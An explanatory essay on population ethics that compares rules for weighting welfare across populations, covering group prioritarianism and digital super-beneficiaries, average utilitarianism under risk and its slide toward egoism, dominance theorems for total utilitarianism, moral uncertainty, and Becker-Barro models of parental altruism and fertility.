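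That seems fair for votes, because otherwise anyone with enough money could win an election by making copies. But it doesn't follow that a copy's suffering matters only a ninety-ninth as much as the original's did. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. They also suggest that society could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even if each copy had the same moral status as other similar minds. An agent could therefore give copies less political power and still give their welfare full weight.

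Separate totals have a much stronger effect on how much each individual counts. Sparing a human 10 units of suffering adds 0.1 to the human average, while sparing one of the 9,900 digital minds the same suffering adds about 0.001 to theirs. The human therefore counts 99 times as much, even if the two experiences are exactly alike.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

Adding up group averages limits how much a group can gain by having more members, but not how much it can gain by having members with exceptionally good lives. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to "Sharing the World with Digital Minds"*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate the two. They define a "super-beneficiary" as an individual that is far better than a human at turning resources into welfare, but their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could be very numerous.

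Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers beings with both advantages. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten "supers", each with a hundred times the human's welfare. Replacing the human with ten supers raises both total and average welfare. It is therefore also an improvement under the rules between total and average utilitarianism, as long as total concern never falls with population and average welfare is positive. Giving extra weight to the badly off doesn't change this result. If we sum the square roots of people's welfare, a human at 1 contributes 1, while ten supers at 100 contribute 10 each. Replacement is also an improvement under a critical-level rule, unless the critical level is extremely high. We can repeat the step until no humans are left, and Hong concludes that nearly every standard theory based on welfare favours a world of supers alone.

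Separate averages would not prevent most of this. If all the humans have welfare 1, their average is still 1 when a single human remains, so only the last replacement counts as a loss to the group. Hong works with each group's total welfare, mainly to keep the exposition simple, and allows that other measures of a group's welfare could take its place. For humans and supers, the value of an outcome is then

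V = g(total welfare of supers) + g(total welfare of humans),

where g is a function that rises more and more slowly. A further unit of welfare then adds less value when it goes to a group that already has a lot. Hong calls the view group prioritarianism, because it gives priority to groups in the way that prioritarianism gives it to badly off individuals.

Suppose we divide a fixed stock of resources between the two groups, and the supers get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit. Hong calculates the best division when g is a square root or a logarithm, and the same method works for other powers.

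| Function applied to each group's total welfare | Best share of resources for humans |
|---|---|
| Power of 3/4 | 0.0000001% |
| Square root | 0.1% |
| Power of 1/4 | 9% |
| Logarithm | 50% |

Hong's theory leaves open which function is right, so it supports a share for humans without settling whether that share should be tiny or half of everything. The function also determines how well the rule resists copying. If all the humans and digital minds in the earlier example have the same welfare, copying reduces humans' share of concern for small changes in welfare from 50% to about 9% under the square root, but leaves it at 50% under the logarithm. The logarithm therefore gives each group something like a fixed total, but it also implies that no benefit to the supers could make up for human welfare falling to zero. Neither function is defined for a group whose total welfare is negative, which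 is a serious gap in a theory that should also apply to miserable populations.

Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar division without changing how welfare is weighted. As a compromise between people with different moral views, they suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be very rich because digital minds would create so much wealth. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, objects that a total utilitarian who couldn't have both would still choose the AIs over the humans. It recommends weighting people's welfare by how closely we are connected to them. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted, as a difficulty for this kind of proposal, that we may have closer ties to AI assistants and colleagues than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

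### Who decides what counts as a group?

How people are divided into groups largely determines what Hong's rule recommends. If everyone is in one group, the rule ranks outcomes by total welfare and favours replacement. If each person is a separate group, the rule becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which also favours replacement.

Hong suggests looking for features that explain large differences in welfare, such as whether someone is a human or a super. Having a surname that begins with K is not such a feature. But Hong also thinks that a human minority should count as a separate group among AIs with the same level of welfare, so a difference in welfare can't be necessary. Hong says we have to decide which groups matter partly by asking which distributions of resources seem better. This may be a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it weakens the argument against replacement, because someone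 who doubts that humans deserve a protected share will also doubt that they should count as a separate group.

Separate totals also create an incentive to divide groups. If each group's score is the square root of its total welfare, one group with a total of 1,000 scores about 31.6, while two groups with 500 each score 44.7 together. Hong considers a society that creates a new group by slightly oppressing bald people, which could raise the score even though some people lose and nobody gains. To prevent this, Hong treats outcomes containing different groups as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Oppressing bald people then makes the world neither better nor worse, which Hong admits is unsavoury.

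The principle also means that a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one with humans and supers. Hong welcomes this because it means we have no reason to create supers. Once supers exist, the human group is part of the world's history whether or not humanity survives, so we can compare a future where humanity survives with one where it goes extinct, and extinction can be worse under the principle.

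Digital minds might still increase their share by forming more groups. If the 9,900 minds became 99 groups of 100, and each group had its own fixed total, the humans' share would fall to 1% again. Hong replies to a similar worry that we couldn't make each super a separate group, because society would have to treat each one in a completely different way. This reply seems too optimistic, because Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

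Group membership may not be fixed either, though fixed membership would have avoided the objection to Grill. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that a human could survive as a computer emulation, in which case a person might move from the human group to the digital one. Suppose there are two humans, at welfare 10 and 4, and one digital mind at 1. If the second human becomes a digital mind and everyone loses 0.5, the sum of the group averages rises from 8 to 11.5. The value under Hong's rule with a square root also rises, from 4.74 to 5.08.

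### Why should a member of a small group count for more?

Hong argues that we already care about groups as well as individuals. In one example, we can either protect a habitat where 100 polar bears will each have 5 units of welfare a year, or build a shopping mall there that gives 1,000 humans an extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, but many people would protect the bears. Hong also mentions reparations to a group that was oppressed in the past but is now as well off as its former oppressors.

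These judgements may be right even if rarity doesn't make a polar bear's welfare matter more. We might value the survival of the species, or think that people owe compensation for past wrongs. Hong aims to explain such judgements using welfare alone, but a group's welfare here is just the welfare of its members, and none of them suffers more because the group is small.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that we might test any arrangement against the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. This principle conflicts with giving humans extra weight just for being human. They allow that very different minds may need different treatment, but warn that people have used similar claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Someone who wants to protect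 humanity could instead reserve resources for it, or limit copying, without claiming that a human's pain matters more than an identical pain in a member of a larger group.

Hong accepts that group priority can have harsh results for large groups. In one example, there are a few extremely well-off royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the larger population or create one more royal with an acceptable life. If g rises slowly enough, creating the royal is better. A square root avoids this result when the larger population is big enough, because doubling its welfare then adds a great deal of value. But if g has an upper limit, the larger population may already be so close to it that doubling its welfare adds almost nothing. Hong accepts some results of this kind as part of taking a middle course, since a rule that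 always favoured the masses might give all our resources to insects, and one that always favoured the few might give them all to the supers.

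## Choosing when the size of the population is unknown

Nobody knows how many people will ever live, or how many other beings have welfare. The standard way to choose under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Under a fixed total, each person's weight is 1/N, where N is the size of the population, so each person counts for more in outcomes where fewer people exist.

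Suppose the world contains either 10 people or 1,000, with equal probability, and the agent can't change which. One policy would give one unit of welfare to one person if the world is small. Another would give one unit to each of ten people if the world is large.

| | One unit for one person in the small world | One unit for each of ten people in the large world |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the average if that world is real | 0.1 | 0.01 |
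| Rise in the expected average | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Rise in the expected total | 0.5 | 5 |
| Rise in the expected total divided by expected population | 0.00099 | 0.0099 |

An agent who maximises the expected average should count the first policy as ten times as valuable as the second, although the second is just as likely to work and would help ten times as many people.

The last row of the table uses a different way of averaging under risk, which divides expected total welfare by expected population (505 in this case). This reverses the order of the two policies. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, credits the rule to Teruji Thomas. When the agent's choice does not affect how many people exist, every option has the same expected population, so the rule ranks options by expected total welfare.

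The trouble comes when the choice does affect the number of people. Tarsney compares two lotteries with two equally likely states.

| | First state | Second state | Expected total ÷ expected population |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second lottery | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second lottery has the higher average in both states, but the ratio rule ranks the first higher. The rule therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it leads to a better outcome whatever happens. This is a serious problem for averagers, who would be choosing an option they know will turn out worse by their own standard.

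Another way to average under risk is to calculate each possible person's expected welfare, given that they exist, and then average the results. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, show that this rule fails in the same way. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Under one option, Ann and Bob both exist at 5 in the first state, and Bob exists alone at 1 in the second. Under the other option, Ann exists alone at 6 in the first state, and both exist at 2 in the second. The second option has the higher average in each state, but the rule favours the first because Ann's and Bob's expectations are 5 and 3 under that option, compared with 4 and 2 under the second.

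Maximising the expected average never violates statewise dominance, so an averager has a good reason to prefer it. The extra weight on people in small worlds also shrinks if the agent counts a large background population that exists in both worlds. With a million such people, each person's weight is 1/1,000,010 in the small world and 1/1,001,000 in the large one, a difference of about 0.1%.

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) works out the same effect for a bet. One copy of an agent exists if a coin lands heads, and two exist if it lands tails. Each copy can pay £x for a coupon that is worth £1 on tails. If b other people also exist, buying lowers the average by x/(1 + b) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + b) on tails. An averager should therefore pay up to (2 + 2b)/(4 + 3b) pounds, which is 50p with no other people, about 65p with ten, and close to 67p with very many. A total utilitarian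 should pay up to 67p regardless of b. But the other people have this effect on the averager only if the agent is sure that they exist.

### How averaging leads to egoism

Solipsism is the hypothesis that only you exist. If it were true, the average welfare would be your own. Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and thinks that otherwise 10^18 beings have welfare, an estimate based on past mammals and rounded down. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

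| | Rise in the average if others exist | Rise if only she exists | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | almost 1 | 10^−9 | |
| A million units for others | 10^−12 | 0 | about 10^−12 |
| One unit for herself | 10^−18 | 1 | about 10^−9 |

She is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times as much good as taking the unit for herself. But taking it has a thousand times the expected value, so she should take it. In general, her own welfare counts for about p × N times as much as anyone else's (a billion times in this case), where p is the probability of solipsism and N is the number of beings if solipsism is false.

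The argument still works if one in a billion is too high a probability for solipsism. She should take the unit for herself at any probability above about 10^−12, and to give her own welfare no noticeable extra weight she would need a probability well below 10^−18. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence that solipsism is false. Tarsney argues that, because there is so little agreement in metaphysics, we should put at least 10% on our ordinary picture of the world being fundamentally wrong, and at least a tenth of that on alternatives that people have already thought of. Solipsism is one of those, and Tarsney doesn't think it is many orders of magnitude less likely than the others. These are rough guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off.

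Averaging over fewer beings reduces the effect. If she included only ten billion living humans, her own welfare would get about ten times as much weight as another person's, but she would have to defend leaving out everyone else.

Variable-value rules, under which total concern grows with population but levels off, also reduce it. Tarsney uses the bounded rule with k set at a billion. A person who exists alone then has a weight of about 1, and each of 10^18 people has a weight of about a billionth, so the agent in the table should help the others after all. But if she expects 10^22 beings, which is closer to an estimate for all vertebrates, her own welfare counts 10,000 times as much as anyone else's, so she should take one unit for herself rather than give one unit each to a thousand others.

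Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives most of its weight to the worst off, is far more extreme. Suppose β is 0.99999 and at least a billion beings are worse off than anyone the agent can help. Giving one unit of welfare each to a million of the beings the agent can help then adds less than 10^−4337 to the value of the world. If solipsism is true, the agent is the only being and therefore the worst off, so one unit for the agent has an expected value of about 10^−9. A β closer to 1 would avoid this, but Tarsney expects that it would make the rule almost indistinguishable from total utilitarianism in practice.

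### Small worlds and doubtful sentience

Solipsism is only the most extreme case of a small population. Tarsney also considers an averager who is 99% confident that the universe will eventually have contained 10^50 beings with welfare, and gives 1% to a total of only 10^20. The same improvement raises the average 10^30 times as much in the smaller universe, so even after allowing for the probabilities it matters about 10^28 times as much there. The averager should act almost entirely on a hypothesis she thinks is probably false. (If the future is going to be vast, she may also be able to help far more people, which could offset some of this.)

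The same thing happens when the agent is unsure which beings have welfare at all. Suppose an averager is 90% confident that insects do, and thinks that 10^15 beings have welfare if insects are included and 10^12 if they aren't. One unit of welfare for a human adds about 1.01 × 10^−13 to the expected average, and one unit for an insect adds 9 × 10^−16. The human's unit counts about 112 times as much, whereas under constant weight it would count only 1.11 times as much. The averager almost ignores insects despite probably believing they have welfare, because if they do, the population is so large that one unit barely changes the average. Tarsney expects the same result for other invertebrates and for relatively simple artificial intelligences.

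Tarsney leaves three responses open. We could reject averaging and the related rules, pair them with a special theory of choice under risk, or accept that the best way to make the world better is to act selfishly. Few people who care about average welfare will want the third. The ratio rule, an example of the second, violates statewise dominance. Ignoring very small probabilities would deal with solipsism, but not with insects or the size of the future, because chances of 10% and 1% are too large to ignore.

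The online essay *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* tries to keep both averaging and expected value by changing the probabilities. It uses the Self-Indication Assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible people. Your existence is then evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. If there would be 10^18 other people were solipsism false, the probability of solipsism falls from 10^−9 to about 10^−27. Your welfare affects the average about 10^18 times as much if solipsism is true, but multiplying 10^18 by 10^−27 gives only 10^−9, so your welfare gets almost no extra weight.

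The cancellation is exact because the assumption multiplies a world's probability by N, and the fixed total divides each person's weight by N. In the example of the two worlds, the probabilities become 10/1,010 and 1,000/1,010, and the two policies raise the expected average by 0.00099 and 0.0099, the same figures the ratio rule gives. So when a choice doesn't affect the size of the population, an averager who accepts the assumption will agree with an ordinary total utilitarian who does not accept it.

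The assumption is controversial, though. One reader of the essay argued that it makes an infinite population practically certain, in which case hardly anything we do could change the average. The essay's author agreed that this was a weakness and mentioned a problem raised by Nick Bostrom. If two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, a philosopher who accepts the assumption can tell physicists to cancel the experiment that would decide between them, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Another reader pointed out that the egoism returns unless you are certain of the assumption. With a 1% chance that it is wrong, the probability of solipsism is still about 10^−11, and your own welfare counts ten million times as much as a stranger's.

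### Small chances of enormous populations

Constant weight avoids these problems, because a unit of welfare counts the same however many people exist. But it sets no limit on how valuable a large population can be, so a tiny chance of an enormous population can outweigh everything else.

Suppose we can choose between a gamble and the certainty of world A, where 1,000 people have welfare 10. The gamble has a one in a million chance of producing 20 billion people at welfare 1, and otherwise produces world M, where 1,000 people live in misery at −10. The 20 billion people add 20,000 to the gamble's expected total welfare and world M subtracts just under 10,000, so the result is very slightly more than world A's 10,000. Total utilitarianism therefore favours the gamble, and it would do so however small the chance of the good outcome, provided the happy population were large enough. Arrhenius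 and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, call this the Risky Very Sadistic Conclusion. They note that people praise total utilitarianism for never ranking miserable populations above happy ones, yet under risk it can recommend an option that will almost certainly produce a miserable population.

Averaging has a similar problem with the quality of lives rather than their number. An averager would prefer to world A a gamble that almost always leads to world B, where 100,000 people have welfare 1, but has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a single person with a welfare of ten million. The gamble's expected average is about 11, compared with 10 in world A. An averager can avoid this by limiting how good one life can be. A total utilitarian would need to limit both the quality of lives and their number.

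Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove the general point in a line. Let x be a wonderful outcome and y a terrible one, and let p be the probability of y in a gamble. If there is no upper limit on value V, some prize z has a value greater than

(V(x) − p × V(y)) / (1 − p),

and the gamble between y and z is then better in expectation than having x for certain. This has nothing to do with population in particular, and a critic could blame expected value instead. They answer that the best-known arguments for utilitarianism, including Harsanyi's, rely on the same feature of expected value, so utilitarians can't easily give it up.

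The online post *Against difference making risk aversion* observes that putting an upper limit on value, which is one way out, tends to bring egoism back. In a crowded universe, value is probably close to a limit already, so further improvements add little. Suppose value is kT/(k + T), where T is total welfare and k is a billion. If T is 10^18, one more unit of welfare adds about 10^−18 to value. If you are alone and T is small, it adds about 1. So if you give solipsism a one-in-a-billion probability, your own welfare again counts a billion times as much as anyone else's.

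*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) suggests a weaker rule for choosing, which only requires an agent to avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level. This rule often leaves the agent free to ignore expected value. But if the agent is very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, many options with higher expected value become dominant, and the agent must choose them. The exceptions are options whose advantage depends on a small enough probability of an extreme payoff. A total utilitarian could therefore insure a house without having to accept the gamble on world M. This seems the most promising reply, though the rule only permits the agent to refuse such gambles and doesn't imply that refusing is better.

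### A theorem about people who are sure to exist

Tarsney's argument depends on very small probabilities, but expected averaging also goes wrong in a simple case from Gustafsson and Spears. The case has two equally likely states, and every life in it is good.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| First state | Ann at 1, Bob at 1 | Ann at 1, Bob at 9 |
| Second state | Bob alone at 7 | Bob alone at 1 |

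Ann's prospects are the same under both options, but the second is better for Bob, because it gives him an even chance of 1 or 9 rather than 1 or 7. Yet the expected average is 4 under the first option and only 3 under the second, because Bob would get the 7 in a world where his welfare has a weight of 1, and the 9 in a world he shares with Ann, where its weight is 1/2.

Several of an averager's usual replies don't work against this objection. It involves no bad lives, so it doesn't matter where the zero level is, and it doesn't compare existing with not existing. An averager might insist that the ancient Egyptians' welfare is relevant, but Ann, unlike them, doesn't become better or worse off. Variable-value and rank-discounted rules can fail in the same way.

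Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, turn the example into a theorem. They assume six axioms:

- For any two outcomes without risk, one is at least as good as the other.
- It makes no difference which people have which levels of welfare.
- For a given set of people, a small enough change in welfare never reverses a strict ranking.
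- There is at least one population to which we could add a person, at some welfare of zero or more, without making the outcome better or worse.
- An option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and better if its outcome is also better in some state.
- Suppose two options contain the same people in each state, and everyone who might not exist has the same fixed welfare, if they exist, under both. If we can reorder the equally likely states of one option so that everyone who is sure to exist does at least as well in each state as under the other, and someone does better, then that option is better.

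These assumptions imply that we must rank options by the expected value of a sum over people. Each person contributes f(u) − f(c), where u is the person's welfare, f is an increasing function and c is a critical level. Total utilitarianism is the case where f(u) = u and c = 0, but the theorem also allows a positive critical level and extra concern for the badly off. It excludes any rule that makes a person's contribution depend on how many others exist.

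The axioms don't mention expected value, but part of the proof shows how it follows from them. Suppose someone exists only in the second state, at welfare 5. Adding that person to the first state at the critical level doesn't change how good that state is. The person is now sure to exist, so by the last axiom we can swap the two welfare levels between the states without making the option better or worse. A welfare of 5 therefore counts the same in either state, even if one contains ten other people and the other a thousand.

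Expected averaging satisfies the first five axioms, so an averager has to reject the sixth. (Someone who uses the ratio rule has to reject the fifth.) An averager could reply, as with the Egyptians, that the value of a life depends on who else exists. But that reply is harder to accept here, because it means choosing against the interests of the only person whose interests are at stake.

An egalitarian might reject the sixth axiom for a different reason, because the first option keeps Ann and Bob equal when both exist. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, a later version of the paper, stress that they weakened the axiom to reduce this conflict. Suppose that in one case Ann and Bob will either both get 1 or both get 0, and in another case one of them will get 1 and the other 0. Each person has the same chances in both cases,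 but an egalitarian may prefer the case in which they end up equal. The sixth axiom allows this preference, because it requires the same reordering of states for everybody, but the six axioms together rule it out.

Some philosophers also dispute the first axiom, because they think populations of different sizes are not always comparable. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) drops completeness and uses a similar principle about individual prospects. The result is a rule with a set of critical levels instead of a single one, so dropping completeness does not bring back averaging. If the set runs from 0 to 2, and an option counts as better only if it does better at every level in the set, worlds A and B are not comparable, because B does better at 0 and A does better at 2. Gustafsson and colleagues reply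 that such gaps would have bad practical effects. We might be unable to say that limiting climate change is better than allowing large temperature rises, because different people would exist in each case.

### When the agent is unsure which rule is right

Many people who have read this literature are unsure which rule to accept. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider treating this uncertainty like any other. The agent would multiply the value each rule gives an option by their confidence in that rule, then add up the results. Greaves and Ord show that, as the number of people at stake grows, this method leads the agent to do what the total view recommends, even if the agent thinks the total view is probably false.

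On the total view, adding a person at welfare 4 to N people at welfare 10 is always a gain of 4. Under averaging it is a loss of 6/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows, and variable-value rules behave similarly when N is large. So an agent with any fixed confidence in the total view will follow it once N is large enough. Greaves and Ord point out that this is the opposite of what Hurka wanted, since the agent follows the total view most closely when the population is large.

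In choices about extinction or settling other planets, the total view dominates because its stakes grow without limit while those of its rivals stay bounded. In one example, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would last another million years after avoiding extinction, with seven billion new people each century, the gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the view that only present people matter. An agent should then make the sacrifice if their confidence in the total view is more than about 1% of their confidence in the rival view. With fairly cautious assumptions about space settlement, the gain is 100 million times the loss.

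These comparisons need a common scale for the rules, and the constant in front of W(N) now matters a great deal, though it made no difference when we were using one rule at a time. World B is better than world A by 90,000 on the total view, while under averaging A is better by 9 times the fixed total we choose.

| Fixed total under averaging | Amount by which averaging prefers A | Confidence in the total view needed to choose B |
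|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 91% |

The two rules agree on the weight of each person in world A if the fixed total is 1,000, and in world B if it is 100,000. Neither choice is obviously right. But rescaling only raises the population at which the total view decides the choice. If B had a billion people instead of 100,000, about 0.09% confidence in the total view would be enough for it to do so, even with the largest fixed total in the table.

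This holds only if the scale stays the same as the population grows. If we instead reset the fixed total to N whenever there are N people, the loss from adding the person at welfare 4 is always close to 6, and the agent should add the person only if their confidence in the total view is above about 60%. Another method gives every rule the same difference between the best and worst options in each choice, so with two options and two rules the agent follows the rule they think more likely. But adding an irrelevant third option could then change the scale and reverse the decision. Greaves and Ord find that methods of this general kind make it harder for one rule to dominate, but don't always prevent it.

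Giving averaging more influence can also bring back the egoism. Suppose an agent has 90% confidence in the total view and 10% in averaging, and sets the fixed total at 10^18 so that both views give each being a weight of 1 in a population of 10^18. If the agent gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, averaging adds 10^18 × 10^−9 × 0.1 = 10^8 to the weight on the agent's own welfare, making that weight about 100 million times anyone else's. With a fixed total of 1, the addition is negligible.

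Strictly, the rule that determines the choice in large populations is a critical-level rule. Having 40% confidence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 10 has the same effect as having 50% confidence in a critical level of 2. At that level, each person in world B counts as a loss of 1, so making B larger would strengthen the agent's preference for A. Greaves and Ord think the effective level will usually be low enough for a large future to count as good, but an agent who takes high critical levels seriously might disagree.

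The method also leads anyone with even a tiny amount of confidence in rules of this kind to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion about lives just above the effective critical level. Greaves and Ord compare this with Bostrom's example of an unarmed mugger who promises any finite reward you name in return for your wallet. If there is some chance he can deliver, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. They accept that such cases may be a reason to modify expected value when probabilities are extremely small. But they think an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views at least about 1% credence, which makes decisions about extinction more like buying house insurance than like paying the mugger.

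That seems right about the size of the probabilities, but it doesn't settle whether we should trade off moral theories against each other as if they were possible states of the world. Greaves and Ord allow that someone might reasonably reject the method because of these results. The alternatives they consider have problems too. For example, if an agent has 10% confidence in their favourite rule and less in each of many others, always following that rule could lead them to choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

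## Agents with interests of their own: altruists, parents and planners

Once an agent also cares about her own welfare, the constant in front of W(N) sets the rate at which she will trade her welfare for other people's. Suppose she puts a weight of 1 on herself and maximises

own welfare + w(N) × (sum of the others' welfare),

where N is now the number of other people. The choice of rule then matters even if she knows N exactly and cannot change it.

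Suppose she can give up one unit so that each of the N others gains 0.05. She should do so if her total concern for others, W(N), is above 20, because 0.05 × W(N) is then more than 1. If her total concern is fixed at 1, she never makes the sacrifice, since the benefit counts as 0.05 whether it goes to ten people or ten billion. If she gives each person a constant weight of 0.01, she makes it once N exceeds 2,000.

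| Total concern for N others | Limit as N grows | Others needed before she makes the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 × N | none | more than 2,000 |
| 0.01 × √N | none | more than 4 million |
| 0.01 × kN/(k + N), with k = 1,000 | 10 | no number is enough |
| 0.01 × kN/(k + N), with k = 10,000 | 100 | more than 2,500 |

Raising the fixed total to 21 would make her give up the unit for any number of people, but if there were only one, that person's welfare would count 21 times as much as her own.

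### Indifference to each person, or unlimited sacrifice

Both simple rules have extreme implications when there are many other people. If welfare is measured in years of good life and eight billion others exist, then with a fixed total of 1, saving a stranger from losing 50 years is worth 50 years divided by eight billion, or about a fifth of a second of the agent's own life. She still cares about humanity as a whole, since an extra year for everyone else counts as much as an extra year for herself, but she is almost indifferent to each person in it.

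If an altruist gives each of 8 billion other people a constant weight of 0.01 relative to herself, her total concern for them is 80 million. She should then give up two and a half years of her life so that each of them can live one second longer, and 40 years so that each can live 16 seconds longer. With a constant weight, she should accept any sacrifice if enough people gain.

We might blame that result on adding up tiny benefits, since at the same weight she should give up her last 40 years of life to save more than 80 strangers who would each gain 50 years, which sounds heroic but not absurd. Tiny benefits can't explain the fixed total's wrong answer, which concerns a large benefit to an identifiable person. A larger total doesn't solve the problem. To give each of eight billion people a weight of 0.01, she would need a total of 80 million, and if only one other person existed, that person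 would count 80 million times as much as she does.

A small fixed total works better as a guide to voting. The online essay *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes a country of ten million rich people and ten million poor people outside it, each with a hundredth of a rich person's wealth. If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, a gift of $100 from a rich person to a poor one raises the recipient's welfare about 100 times as much as it lowers the giver's. A rich agent who gives each other person's welfare the same weight, relative to her own, should make the gift if that weight is above 1/100. A law that takes $100 from every rich citizen and gives $100 to every poor person would take the same amount from her, but the net welfare gain to everyone else would be about a billion times her loss, so she should support it if her weight on each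 person is above about one billionth.

An agent can therefore consistently refuse to give privately and vote for the tax. If her concern for the 20 million others has a fixed total, that total must be above 200,000 for her to make the private gift, but only above about 0.02 for her to support the law. Doubling both populations would double the total needed for the gift and leave the total needed for the law unchanged. Someone with a fixed total of 1 would support the law in a country of any size, but would give nothing privately in all but the tiniest countries.

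### Parents and their children

Economists have built a theory of family size on an objective of this kind. Becker and Barro (1986), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, describe a parent who cares about their own consumption and about how well off their children are. If there are n children, all equally well off, the parent's utility is

U₀ = v(c₀) + a(n) × n × U₁,

where v(c₀) is the utility of the parent's own consumption, U₁ is each child's utility, and a(n) is the weight on each child. For most of their analysis they assume that a(n) = αn^(−ε). Total concern for the children is then αn^(1−ε), so the growth exponent θ is 1 − ε. The constant α is the weight on an only child, and ε is the percentage by which the weight on each child falls when the number of children rises by one per cent.

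The table compares one child with four at α = 0.5.

| ε | Weight on an only child | Weight on each of four | Total for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

A parent of four cares about the children together twice as much as about themselves at ε = 0, equally at ε = 0.5 and half as much at ε = 1. If the parent's concern for themselves is set at 1, a fourth child as well off as the first three adds 0.5 to the parent's total concern at ε = 0, 0.13 at ε = 0.5 and nothing at ε = 1. A parent with a fixed total (ε = 1) would therefore never pay to raise a second child for the child's sake. Becker and Barro keep ε below 1 to avoid this.

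Their model needs an upper limit on ε that is below 1. Suppose that descendants share 100 units of consumption and that v(c) = c^0.4. One descendant who gets all 100 units contributes 6.3 before we multiply by α. Four descendants with 25 units each contribute 7.2 at ε = 0.5, but only 5.5 at ε = 0.7. With the higher ε, the parent would rather have one rich descendant than four poorer ones, even if the extra three cost nothing to raise. In this example, ε must be below 0.6 for a parent to want children who are costly on balance. Such parents have to accept, on a small scale, the same trade of quality for quantity that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion when it has no limit.

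Critics complained that such parents ignore their grandchildren. Becker and Barro reply that the children care about their own children in the same way, so concern passes down the family. Total concern for the generation i steps away is α^i × N^(1−ε), where N is the number of descendants in that generation. If α = 0.5 and everybody has two children, every later generation gets a total of 1 at ε = 0, so the sum over all generations is infinite. At ε = 0.5, the totals are 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on, and add up to about 2.4. At ε = 1, the totals add up to 1.

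### What the exponent implies for family size

We can find the model's long-run family size by asking how much a parent should save. Each unit saved grows to 1 + r by the time the children are adults, so each of n children gets (1 + r)/n. Each child has a weight of αn^(−ε), and the gain to all of them therefore counts as α(1 + r)n^(−ε). If the children will be as rich as the parent, the parent has no reason to save more or less when this equals 1, which gives

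n = [α(1 + r)]^(1/ε).

A one per cent rise in α or in 1 + r thus increases the number of children by about 1/ε per cent. Suppose α is 0.5 and a generation lasts 25 years. If the interest rate rises from 3% to 4% a year, the number of children per adult rises from 1.10 to 1.78 at ε = 0.5, and from 1.20 to 3.16 at ε = 0.25. When the return on saving rises, the parent's concern for each child has to fall to offset it, and in this model it falls when the parent has more children. If concern for each child falls only slightly as the number of children rises, the parent has to have many more children to offset the higher return. At ε = 0, n drops out of the condition.

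Wages do not appear in the formula, although richer people generally have fewer children. *A Contribution to the Economic Theory of Fertility* (Córdoba and Ripoll, 2010) traces the absence of wages to the assumption that parents can leave their children debts as well as wealth. Parents who cannot leave debts cannot recover the cost of a child from the child's later earnings, and wages can then affect how many children they have. *The Elasticity of Intergenerational Substitution, Parental Altruism, and Fertility Choice* (Córdoba and Ripoll, 2018) applies a model in which parents cannot leave debts to the American states. It finds that the average family would like to leave debts, and in that case the formula gives only a lower bound on family size.

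Córdoba and Ripoll's model uses ε = 0.288, or a growth exponent of about 0.71. They take the figure from a survey of what parents would pay to relieve a child's respiratory illness, in which the amount fell by about 0.29% for each 1% increase in the number of children. They then set α at 0.307 to match what American families spend on a child. With these values, an only child has a weight of 0.31, and four children have about 0.21 each, or 0.82 in total. Other fitted models they mention use values of ε between 0.35 and 0.6.

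All these values lie between constant weight and a fixed total, but fertility data do little to narrow the range. Córdoba and Ripoll can also match their targets with ε at 0.5 or 0.8 if they change how readily parents trade their own consumption for their children's. The same birth rates are then compatible with growth exponents from 0.2 to 0.71. If they instead assume, as the original model does, that people trade consumption between generations as readily as between years of their own lives, ε must be at least 0.4. Even then, the model fits only if people are far more willing to shift consumption over time than most studies find.

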